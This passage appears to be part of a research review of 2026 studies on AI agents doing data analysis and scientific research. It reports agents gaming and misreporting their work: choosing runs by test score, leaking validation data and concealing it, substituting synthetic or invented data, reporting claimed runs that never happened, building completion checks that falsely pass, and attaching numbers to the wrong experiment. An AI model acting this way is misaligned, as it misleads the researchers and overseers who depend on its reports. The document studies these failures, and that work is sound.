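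Newer models and better instructions helped. The best combination, Opus 5 with a revised prompt, averaged 91 per cent when LLM judges with access to the reference solutions rated its decisions. It still made errors that spoiled some complete conversions.

### A clinical analysis with a published answer

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, tested an agent on a complete analysis of patient data. They used a published study of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The original researchers had released their data and analysis script, so Wu and colleagues could compare the agent's numbers and code with those of the original study.

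The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three modes: Chat, Code and the more autonomous Cowork. It had three tasks: propose research questions, write and carry out an analysis plan, and carry out a plan the researchers had written. It did each task three times in each mode, for a total of 27 runs. Eighteen runs included an analysis, and 17 of those produced results.

The agent chose the right statistical framework in all nine plans it wrote. The estimated median times for three outcomes were nearly identical across the 17 completed analyses. For example, the median time to reach good vision was always 2.03 or 2.04 years.

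The stable medians did not reveal errors in the code. When the agent wrote its own plan in Chat or Code mode, all six runs included 5,794 eyes for the good-vision outcome instead of 5,978. The code used "greater than" where the analysis needed "greater than or equal to", which dropped 184 eyes at the boundary. A better plan didn't reliably produce better code. One of the two best plans led to a script that crashed, and the other led to a regression that included a variable the plan had excluded.

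Given the researchers' plan, seven of the eight completed runs had the right number of eyes. The plan also said to leave the number of injections out of the regression and explained why, but several runs included it. The published hazard ratio for starting vision was 1.43, which means that eyes with five more letters of starting vision reached good vision at a 43 per cent higher rate. Four of the eight runs came close to this value, and the other four gave hazard ratios between 1.22 and 1.26.

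Even a run that matched the published value could have a weakness in its method. The regression assumes that a variable's effect stays proportionally constant over time, and later tests showed that several variables in the published model violated this assumption. None of the agent's original analyses tested the assumption, and only one mentioned it. When Wu and colleagues asked for the test in a follow-up, the agent completed it in 17 of 18 runs.

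The agent also wrote a narrative summary of each completed analysis. Reviewers judged eight of the 17 summaries fully satisfactory, found minor issues in seven, and found clinically meaningful errors in two. In one, the agent claimed that the drug aflibercept was superior for an outcome on which the published study had found no drug effect. In the other, a coding error had reversed the direction of a result. The agent didn't question the calculation and wrote that patients with better starting vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for less time.

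The study covers one cleaned dataset and one model that newer models have surpassed, so its counts are not general error rates. Claude could also recall some of the published results. However, its code produced a count of 5,794 eyes even though it recalled the correct figure of 5,978, which suggests that it computed its answers instead of repeating the paper.

### How data leakage raises a score

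Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model or the analysis. In the invented project, suppose method B is no better than method A and correctly labels 71.4 per cent of images outside its training folder. The test set has 1,000 images, but 100 of them are also in that folder, and the model has memorised their labels.

The model gets all 100 leaked images right, along with about 643 of the other 900. Its reported accuracy is 74.3 per cent, an apparent gain of 2.9 points over A. The code runs normally, and repeating the calculation with the same files gives the same number. Using more seeds won't reveal the problem, because the same images leak every time.

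*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an agent that compared several training configurations by their accuracy on validation data, which should stay out of training. One configuration added 80 examples to the original 200 and scored 75.00 per cent, against 71.67 per cent for the baseline. The agent selected it and reported a gain of 3.33 points, but did not mention that eight of the added examples were altered copies of validation records.

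In a second version of the experiment, the agent had to trace where the added examples came from. It found the eight copies, disclosed them and kept the baseline. It's unclear how much of the gain came from leakage, because the other 72 examples might have helped and the validation score could no longer be used to check whether they had.

Leakage can also occur when a model uses data from after the time of prediction. A model that should predict a patient's outcome on admission might use a measurement that the hospital records only days later. *LeakBench* (2026) tested agents that build such clinical prediction models and found that an agent that controls both the choice of inputs and the evaluation can introduce this leakage while improving the score it was asked to raise. The usual score, AUROC, measures how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who don't, so it can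 rise when the model uses later data.

SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), an AI-written digest, describes a larger study of 220 data-science tasks. Most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation, and stronger models and more complex harnesses did not remove the problem. Leakage was correlated with higher reported accuracy, so choosing the highest-scoring solution would tend to favour solutions with leakage. The digest doesn't give an exact failure rate or correlation, or explain how the researchers identified failures, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. However, the direction of the correlation fits the numerical example and the findings of *LeakBench*.

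### Continuing after a failed check

Many analyses are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, before a factory compares parts, it must check that its measuring gauge is precise enough. Otherwise, apparent differences between the parts may come from the gauge.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents act on the results of such checks. DMAIC stands for Define, Measure, Analyze, Improve and Control, the stages of a common method for improving industrial processes. Its rules determine when an analysis may continue. For instance, a gauge passes if it contributes at most 30 per cent of the variation in the study and can distinguish at least five categories of part.

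The benchmark has 97 tasks with simulated data, based on 15 industrial cases. At 40 decision points, the data comes in two versions. In the "go" version, the check passes and the agent should continue. In the "no-go" version, the check fails and the agent should stop or switch to a valid alternative. An agent that always continues or always stops would therefore get one version in each pair wrong.

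Across 13 models, agents made the right choice in 92 per cent of go cases but only 19 per cent of no-go cases. No model exceeded 25 per cent on the no-go cases under the standard instructions. Under the strict scoring, any calculation that the failed check ruled out counted as an error, even if the agent later left it out of its report.

Industrial-quality experts reviewed a sample of reports without knowing which agent had written them. They estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47 per cent of no-go cases (interval 31 to 61 per cent). By the experts' standard, the agents handled 50 per cent of no-go cases and 75 per cent of go cases correctly. This gap is substantial, though smaller than in the automatic scores.

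Some errors began with a wrong diagnostic value, but often the agent had calculated the check correctly. In 272 cases where a failed check should have prevented an analysis, the agent reported the right values, but it still chose the wrong approach in 201 of them. In 174 of those 201 cases, the failed check appears in the agent's record before the analysis. One group of tasks included a chart showing that a manufacturing process was unstable, but the agents still calculated a capability index, which assumes a stable process, in 216 of 234 attempts.

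Peng and colleagues then told the agents that a justified stop counted as completing the task. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23 to 79 per cent on no-go cases but fell from 82 to 67 per cent on go cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed at 23 per cent on no-go cases. In a smaller follow-up, stating the rules for each check raised DeepSeek's no-go accuracy by 25 points and left its go accuracy almost unchanged, but lowered Astra's go accuracy by 42 points. An instruction that helps one model can therefore make another stop when it should continue.

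Agents did much better on 16 genetics tasks than on the industrial tasks, which were built the same way. With instructions that set out the protocol, three OpenAI models made the right choice in 62 of 72 no-go decisions. When the instructions gave only the thresholds and left out what should follow from a failed check, correct first attempts fell from 20 to 17 out of 24. The genetics and industrial tasks also differed in other ways, so the wording of the instructions can't explain the whole improvement.

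An agent in the invented project could fail in the same way by calculating a p-value of 0.41 and then writing that method B improves accuracy. A researcher could specify in the request that if Welch's test gives a p-value above 0.05, the agent must write on the slide that the runs don't show a difference. The DMAIC-Bench results suggest that this may help, but the researcher would still have to check the slide.

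### Judging what correct numbers mean

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra judged scientific claims more accurately when they could investigate them with brain-imaging data. *NIBench* (2026) found that both models judged 73.1 per cent of the claims correctly with the data. Without it, Claude scored 59.3 per cent and Astra 40.7 per cent.

Neither model labelled a supported claim as contradicted, or a contradicted claim as supported. Their errors were in judging whether the evidence was strong enough for a definite conclusion. Astra was too cautious in 22 judgements and too certain in seven, while Claude tended to be too certain. In one case, both found that six of 36 people with two biological signs of Alzheimer's disease had progressed to dementia, compared with two of more than 340 people without them. The difference in rates is large, but it is based on eight cases of dementia, so the agents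 had to decide how firm a conclusion they could draw.

In longer projects, agents often reach conclusions that don't match their methods. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 attempts at research tasks, 100 from each of eight models. It found a discrepancy between method and conclusion in 77.5 per cent of attempts. It also found circular validation, which means testing a result against something that already depends on it, in 69.0 per cent. These tasks covered whole research projects and gave agents many chances to fail, so the rates shouldn't be applied to a request for one comparison.

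Other studies show that agents can use sound methods, and that their numbers are sometimes weaker than their methods. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), 137 of 160 agent analyses passed an AI review for major methodological errors. Reviewers with PhD-level statistical training also found sound analyses in a sample, but analyses that passed review could still reach opposing conclusions.

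*CausalDS* (2026) tests causal reasoning with and without data. On its hard exam, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 were among the best models on questions they could answer by reasoning about a described situation, but among the worst on questions that required calculations on data files.

Agents also struggled with numbers on TerraBench, a set of 403 tasks with satellite images and other data about the Earth. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports that agents chose the right tool far more often than they produced an acceptable number. More than 84 per cent of the numerical results fell outside the permitted margin, often because the agent had given the tool the wrong region, period or settings.

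Current evidence therefore indicates that an agent can run code successfully and still not complete a sound analysis. Whether agents get numbers right more often than methods depends on the data and on how much of the method the request specifies.

### Tasks that agents handle well and badly

Agents do best on work with clear rules. *DSAEval* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that they did well on structured data and routine workflows but struggled with unstructured data and complex modelling. *Three Tips We Learnt from Benchmarking Claude as a Quant Analyst*, by Caldwell at the British innovation charity Nesta, reported strong performance when the plan and success criteria were clear. But when an organisation had changed how it reported its figures, agents often produced a clean but incorrect dataset. They did better only when the request mentioned the change.

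Agents now handle these tasks well in many cases, provided that the data are well documented:

- converting files into a specified format
- cleaning structured data according to explicit rules
- choosing a standard statistical method and drafting an analysis plan
- calculating means, medians and similar summaries from a known set of rows
- running a statistical test or diagnostic that the request names

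They are much less reliable at these:

- deciding which trials, patients or runs to exclude, including cases exactly on a boundary
- working out what an ambiguous field means or noticing that its meaning has changed
- following an instruction to leave something out of a model
- noticing data leakage when it improves the score
- stopping or changing course after a failed check
- judging how firm a conclusion a few cases can support
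- completing a long analysis in which every step has to be right

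## Selective reporting and overstated conclusions

A report can mislead even when every number in it is correct. The writer chooses which results to include, and readers usually assume that the ones they see are typical. Selective reporting means reporting only the favourable results without saying how many there were in total. A writer can also overstate a conclusion by claiming more than the results support. An agent can do both, and because it can launch dozens of runs overnight, it often has many results to choose from.

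### How much picking the best run adds

Suppose an agent trains method A 20 times, changing only the random seed, and reports the highest accuracy. The runs differ only by chance, so the best one beats the average through luck. Its expected lead depends on the number of runs, n, and the standard deviation of their accuracies, s.

The calculation assumes that the results are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve):

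1. Express each result as z, its distance from the mean in standard deviations. The chance that one run falls below z is Φ(z), the area under the bell curve to the left of z.
2. The best of n runs falls below z only if all n runs do. Because the runs are independent, the chance of this is Φ(z)ⁿ.
3. The slope of Φ(z)ⁿ gives the probability density of the best result. It equals n Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.
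4. The average of z under this density is the expected lead in standard deviations: ∫ z n Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(z) dz. Multiplying it by s converts it to accuracy points.

For two runs the integral equals 1/√π, or about 0.56. For larger n, a computer can evaluate it numerically.

| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best run | Lead when s = 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16s | 0.58 points |
| 10 | 1.54s | 0.77 points |
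| 20 | 1.87s | 0.93 points |

Reporting only the best of 20 runs adds an average of 0.93 points to a method's score, more than twice the 0.4 points that separated methods A and B in the earlier comparison. If method A's true mean is 71.4 per cent, its best run will score about 72.3 per cent on average. The chance that at least one of the 20 runs beats the mean by at least 0.4 points is about 99 per cent.

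Comparing the best run of each method can still favor the method with more runs. If both methods have the same mean and spread, picking the best run raises their scores equally on average only when both had the same number of runs. With five runs of A and 20 of B, B would lead by an expected 0.35 points even if the methods were equally good.

Choosing the best run is often legitimate. If a researcher picks a model by its validation accuracy and then measures it once on test data that played no part in the choice, the test score is a fair estimate of the model's performance. A reported score is inflated when it is the same score that was used to choose the model.

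### Controlled tests of two research systems

A finished paper seldom shows how its results were chosen, so Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University designed experiments that would make the selection visible. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, they tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems from 2025 that plan experiments, run them and write a paper.

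The researchers invented a task so that the systems couldn't recall published answers. Each example was a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles", determined whether the right answer was "accept" or "reject".

The clearest failure was in how the two systems chose between experiments. Both produce several candidates and use a scoring component, called a reward function, to decide which one to develop or report. The researchers collected sets of five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so the best candidate on training and validation data now had the worst test score. A reward function that ignored test data would have kept choosing the same candidate.

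| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials. The percentages show that test scores influenced the choice, and the best-of-n gain arises when they do. They don't estimate how often a published paper would report the wrong experiment, because validation and test scores rarely disagree this completely in a real project.

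Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems used test labels during training. They flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels at random, so even a system that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80 or 70 per cent. Neither system used the test labels, but both sometimes changed the data. In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used part of the supplied dataset or generated a new one, and three of those runs reported 100 per cent accuracy. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one run and synthetic data in another. It disclosed neither change in its papers, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes omitted such changes from its papers too. An accuracy of 100 per cent can be correct for the substituted data, but a reader would take it for a result on the original dataset.

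In another test, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets for evaluating a method. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly until the researchers showed it the best previous score on each dataset. It then took 47 per cent of its datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels, up from 18 per cent, so its papers would tend to report higher accuracies than if it had chosen evenly.

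The researchers found no evidence that Agent Laboratory or The AI Scientist v2 picked whichever metric made its results look better. They gave each system two equally suitable accuracy metrics and added label errors that lowered one more than the other. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which metric the instructions listed first. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but sometimes replaced them with its own metrics.

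### Three patterns at Goodfire

Goodfire saw related behaviour in its daily work with agents in 2025 and describes three forms of optimism bias in the agents' judgements.

Goodfire calls the first pattern "shortcutting". An agent may generate synthetic data and continue when a bug or a blocked download prevents it from finishing an analysis. In Goodfire's example, an agent that couldn't download a dataset drew the trend it expected the real data to show. The resulting figure appears to show measured data but contains only the agent's prediction. Agents sometimes explain such a substitution in their working text, but someone who receives only the figure won't see the explanation.

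Agents also tend to present weak results as positive, which Goodfire groups under "p-hacking". One agent described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds. On a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of each answer, random guessing scores about 0.5. The same score could be respectable for a rare category, so the report needs to state what guessing would achieve. Agents also highlighted the one input in a hundred that showed the desired effect.

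Goodfire's third pattern is "eureka"-ing, in which an agent mistakes a bug for a discovery. For example, it makes an error that produces 100 per cent accuracy and reports the result as a success. An experienced researcher would first suspect leakage or a broken test. The perfect scores in Luo and colleagues' experiment should have raised the same suspicion, since the instructions gave 70 or 80 per cent as the best known result.

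Goodfire, a company, reported these observations without counts and expected many of the behaviours to disappear as models improved. MLR-Bench, a benchmark from the same year, found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80 per cent of the cases inspected, according to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026). That figure combines invented results with results that were invalid for other reasons, so it can't show how common each of Goodfire's patterns was.

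### Best-of-many reporting in newer agents

Agents have become more capable since these tests. In an update to its September 2026 post, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them. However, an agent may complete a task without reporting it fairly, for example by launching 20 runs and handing over only the best one.

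In InnovationEval, which Owen of Epoch AI published on October 7, 2026, agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, according to a summary by Alfaqeeh and colleagues. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Owen removed the selection that fell outside the task's scope.

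Choosing the best run separately for each dataset inflates results more than choosing one run overall, and it produces a set of scores that no single run achieved. Suppose 20 runs are each tested on four datasets, with independent results and a standard deviation of 0.5 points on each dataset. The standard deviation of a run's average over the four datasets is then 0.25 points, so the run with the best average would score about 0.47 points above the average run. Taking the best run on each dataset separately would add about 0.93 points to every result, and so to the average.

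This calculation works well for near-identical runs. When runs differ meaningfully, such as in model size, part of the best run's lead may be a real improvement. The formula then estimates the lead that chance would produce if the changes had no effect.

### Unpublished research questions and rejected papers

Other recent agents reported unfavourable results openly but still overstated their conclusions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

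Both papers were submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One, which the researchers call Personas, was about whether a language model's personality-like traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights. The other, TabPFN, was about building a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes materially less accurate on new, unlabelled data.

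Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and separate GPU credits. It reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. It needed human help only with logistics and a fault in the harness. The engineering was competent, but the original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, Personas received a 2 and TabPFN a 1.

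The TabPFN agent drew too broad a negative conclusion. It considered six approaches, discarded all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that a detector using the model's internal workings couldn't do better than one without them. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because six failed attempts are little evidence about the approaches the agent didn't try. The agent's own AI reviewer had raised the same objection, which holds even if every failed experiment was genuine.

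The agents also gave too much weight to a favourable review. A separate reviewing agent, which saw only the finished PDF, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict as important context in their final reports. However, when they first submitted their papers, they disclosed that their own review was a "Weak Reject".

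Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes in the agents' logs:

- **Poor judgement about publishable research.** The agents relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and committed to a direction before the evidence justified it.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** They answered criticism of the design with caveats and narrower claims.
- **Ineffective backtracking.** They adjusted individual experiments, but neither abandoned its overall approach and started again.
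- **Poor awareness of resources.** Both left more than half of the money for model use unspent, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline.
- **Instruction drift.** They cut short the required period of exploration and exceeded the nine-page limit.

The researchers also searched the logs and code for deception and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more appealing conclusion. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results were negative. Helper agents misrepresented or invented results five times, but the main agent, which had been instructed to check their work, caught every case. Before the experiment, seven of the 11 collaborators surveyed expected cherry-picking or p-hacking.

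The researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether their findings depended on the model and harness. This agent also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no novel contribution. It managed its budget badly in a different way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. But it recorded its hypotheses in advance, reported a negative finding, and used a dataset with real changes over time or setting, whereas the earlier agents had used mostly synthetic ones.

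Five runs on two questions, including two pilots, can't establish a general failure rate. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. The result is still informative about reporting, because the agents were open about failed experiments but overstated a conclusion anyway.

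### Whether intent matters

Researchers disagree about what to call these behaviours. At a research-integrity conference in Vancouver, Shah said that Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 had fabricated results and hidden unfavourable runs, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in Science. The group's more cautious preprint describes undocumented synthetic data and a biased selection step, but doesn't claim that the systems meant to deceive anyone. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told Science that the core findings deserved to be taken seriously and that such systems come with warnings that humans need to oversee every stage.

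Kirgis and colleagues had a similar disagreement. Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the grader without doing the intended work. The team used the term only for papers that score highly by reporting a marketable result without support.

Someone who only wants to know whether method B is better can mostly ignore the dispute over why an agent chose a particular run. A result inflated by 0.93 points is equally wrong whether the agent chose the run to impress, followed a scoring rule or never considered the effect of choosing. The direction of the errors matters more. A metric chosen by its place in a list may favour one method and penalise another, so such errors can partly cancel over many reports. Selection by test score almost always raises the reported results, so averaging more reports won't remove the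 inflation.

Intent, or something like it, matters more to the people who have to prevent selective reporting. If a reward function uses test scores, its developer can withhold them until the choice is final. If an agent chooses the best run because nobody asked for the average, a clearer request may be enough. But the InnovationEval agents' transcripts showed that they were aware of the selection, so explaining the problem to an agent may not ensure that it discloses what it selected. Asking an agent whether it selected its results is therefore a weak safeguard.

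### What a full list of runs would repair

A report can correct much of the best-of-n problem by listing every attempted run with its settings, seed, status and result, and a reason for each exclusion. In the example with 20 runs of method A, readers would see a mean near 71.4 per cent beside the best result of 72.3, and could tell that chance alone would produce such a lead. If a slide has no room for the full list, the number of runs and the standard deviation of their results still allow a rough correction.

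Selective reporting can also distort claims about the agents themselves. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a pipeline of agents produce a machine-learning paper. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors. Because the researchers reported every attempt, readers know that the system succeeded once in four. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer could submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances.

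Luo and colleagues tested how much more accurately an LLM judge detects flaws in research projects when it has the logs and code as well as the finished paper. For each of the four flaws they studied, they gave the judge 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. The judge classified 51 per cent of the projects correctly from the paper alone, about the same as chance, and 74 per cent with the logs and code. For selection of the best results after the fact, the share of cases it detected rose from 32 to 67 per cent, but even with the logs and code it wrongly flagged 27 per cent of the projects without this flaw. The researchers planted some of the other flaws by hand, including data leakage, and these may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

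This works only if the list is complete. An agent that leaves unfavourable runs out of its report can also leave them out of its list, so separate software should write the entries, as in Wong's append-only record. The list should cover analyses as well as runs. An agent could train each model once, calculate the comparison with ten different filters and report the most favourable version. A list of training runs would not reveal this.

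Even a perfect list would leave some problems. Synthetic data can fill every row if the record doesn't state the data's source, and leakage can raise all the results. The TabPFN agent could have listed each of its failed approaches accurately and still concluded that no approach would work.

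## Numbers attached to the wrong experiment

A number is misattributed when it exists in the result files but belongs to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic from the one given in the report. Suppose a slide in the invented project gives method B's average accuracy as 72.4 per cent. In the result file, 72.4 is the accuracy of seed 1 alone, and the mean of the three finished runs is 71.8. The mistake raises B's lead over A from 0.4 points to 1.0. Searching the files for 72.4 would not expose it, because the search would find the seed 1 result.

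The best evidence on such errors comes from a benchmark that released its agents' papers and working files, and from a later study that compared the papers with the files.

### A benchmark of follow-up papers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine AI agents to continue the work of scientists. Ten scientists, most with ties to US Department of Energy national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. They also set the conditions a successful follow-up had to meet.

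For each task, an agent received the original paper with its code and data, the proposed direction and the conditions. It had to return a new paper, its code and the logs. The agents knew the rules in advance, including that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs. They had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them for up to five rounds if they stopped before judging their work complete.

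All nine agents attempted all 15 tasks, which gave 135 submissions. An LLM judge graded each one four times at three gates, in this order:

1. **Integrity:** the work contains no fabrication or unverifiable claims.
2. **Completeness:** the paper, code and records include everything the task required.
3. **Sufficiency:** the results meet the scientist's conditions for success.

A submission had to meet every criterion at a gate to pass it. Only 21 submissions passed the integrity gate, one of those also passed the completeness gate, and none passed all three. Submissions were most often incomplete because the agent had left out or poorly prepared a required file, such as the training log for each seed or a plan written before the evaluation runs. This happened in 128 submissions.

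The agents differed widely. In this table, the run times come from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who later reanalysed the benchmark.

| Agent | Submissions past the integrity gate (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Task-specific criteria met | Median run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% | 1.3 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% | 2.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 5.3 hours |
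| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 7.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 4.8 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 51.8% | 19.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 7.5 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 5.6 hours |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 13.9 hours |

To pass the gate, a submission had to meet every one of about 18 integrity criteria. This rule understates how well the top three agents did. When Lee and colleagues accepted submissions that met at least 90 per cent of the criteria, Astra passed 13 times, and Sol and Opus 5.5 passed nine times each. The other six agents still never passed, since they typically failed about six or seven criteria per paper.

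The ranking warrants some caution because the agents ran in different harnesses, which may explain part of the gap between their scores. The judge was also GPT-6 Astra, the same model as the top-scoring agent, and the number of passes depends on the judge.

### What the integrity failures consisted of

Lee and colleagues sorted the violations in the 114 failing submissions into overlapping categories. The most common were a mismatch between paper and code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and false claims of completed work (68). These categories could cover anything from an invented experiment to a wrong detail in the methods section.

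Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore looked at the individual criteria. Combining the judge's four gradings gave 2,376 verdicts on integrity criteria, of which 469 were failures. The failure rate depended heavily on what the criterion was about:

| Subject of the criterion | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Agreement between code and paper | 52% |
| Traceability of reported numbers | 38% |
| Disclosure of what stayed fixed in the experiments | 32% |
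| Adherence to the method stated in advance | 27% |
| Claims about what the agent executed | 26% |
| Honest treatment of the baseline | 8% |
| Selective reporting | 5% |
| Hard-coded values, which the agent types into the code and presents as computed | 1% |

The judge's explanations describe typical discrepancies. One paper claimed 400 training epochs (passes through the training data), but the logs recorded 320. Another claimed ten seeds, but the agent had run nine. A third described an "identical schedule" across conditions whose schedules differed, and a fourth described a model term that the final simulation never applied. In each case, the agent had done something similar to what it described.

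These errors vary in importance. Training for 320 epochs may give almost the same accuracy as training for 400, whereas a missing term could change what a simulation represents. The failure rates don't separate minor errors from serious ones.

Some failures were closer to misconduct. Lee and colleagues flagged 23 of 135 submissions for using held-out data during development, which is too many to dismiss. Alfaqeeh and colleagues list leakage of test data among the problems that the judge almost never found. Both findings can be accurate because Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe criteria, while Lee and colleagues count submissions.

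Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 submissions to see how the failures arose. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted a limited check as proof that its work was complete or satisfactory. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of method at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then built a completion checker from the script's list of runs instead of the original plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

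Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake when it concluded that all five methods had ten seeds. Its own listing had ten runs for each of four methods but only one for the fifth, a simple baseline. The error didn't affect the comparison, because the baseline involved no random choices and more runs would have given the same result.

### Checking 256 numbers by hand

A failed traceability criterion doesn't show whether the agent invented the number or copied it from the wrong row. To separate these cases, Alfaqeeh and colleagues drew 18 submissions and labelled 256 numbers by hand. One submission contained no suitable numbers.

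They considered only numbers with at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percentage sign or exponent, because whole numbers are mostly counts, indices and years. This rule also excludes the 400 epochs and the ten seeds, so the hand-labelled sample covers different errors from the examples above.

The annotator read each number in its sentence or table, alongside the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, and could open other files. The agent's notes and prose did not count as evidence.

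| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives the value for the same quantity, experiment and model | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Excluding the last group, 53 of 211 reported results lacked support. Of those 53, 47 (89 per cent) appeared somewhere in the agent's files.

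The sample deliberately contained a high share of numbers that an automatic checker had matched to a source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each number by how many it represented. If they labelled five of 100 similar numbers in a paper, each of the five counted as 20. The weighted share of misattributed numbers is 81 per cent, lower than the unweighted 89 per cent because "not found" numbers had, on average, nearly twice the weight of "wrong source" numbers.

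Both percentages are imprecise. If the 53 numbers were independent, sampling error alone would give the unweighted share a 95 per cent interval of roughly 77 to 96 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger because errors in the same paper often share a cause, such as one faulty script.

The labels were fairly consistent. Two annotators, both study authors, separately labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 45. That count includes four labels that the first annotator revised because they broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source". The original labels may therefore have missed some misattributed numbers.

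### How a number gets the wrong label

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same kinds of mix-up repeatedly:

| Kind of mix-up | In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | A relative error of 0.045 for the proposed method | 0.0453 is a standard deviation from a different run |
| Wrong method | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | 0.99920 is the baseline's fidelity |
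| Wrong average | A mean error over three seeds | The value comes from one seed, or is the absolute error instead of the relative one |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control | 0.1437 belongs to a different arm of the experiment |
| Unrelated line | An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | One step of a program took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting given as a result | A result of 0.1000 for an encoder | 0.1000 is a configuration value |

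Mix-ups like these can reverse a conclusion. If a paper reports a standard deviation as an error, an inaccurate method may look accurate. Attributing the baseline's fidelity (how closely a simulated quantum state matches the correct one) to the proposed method can hide a real difference between the two.

In one task in the benchmark's records, Claude Opus 4.8 created such an error on purpose but did not hide it. It had to adapt a quantum simulation method to chips on which each qubit connects only to its neighbours, and run it on two chip layouts. For two of the four test problems, it skipped the computationally demanding runs on the first layout. It argued that its method would behave exactly like the ordinary version there, as it had on the other two problems. It then edited the script that filled in the paper's numbers to use the ordinary version's result wherever a run of its own method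 was missing.

The agent recorded this decision in its log of attempts, and the substituted values may be right. But they did not come from a run of the proposed method, which the task required. Using a script to insert numbers into a report does not prevent this kind of error, because the script also copies wrong entries.

### What a match in the files can prove

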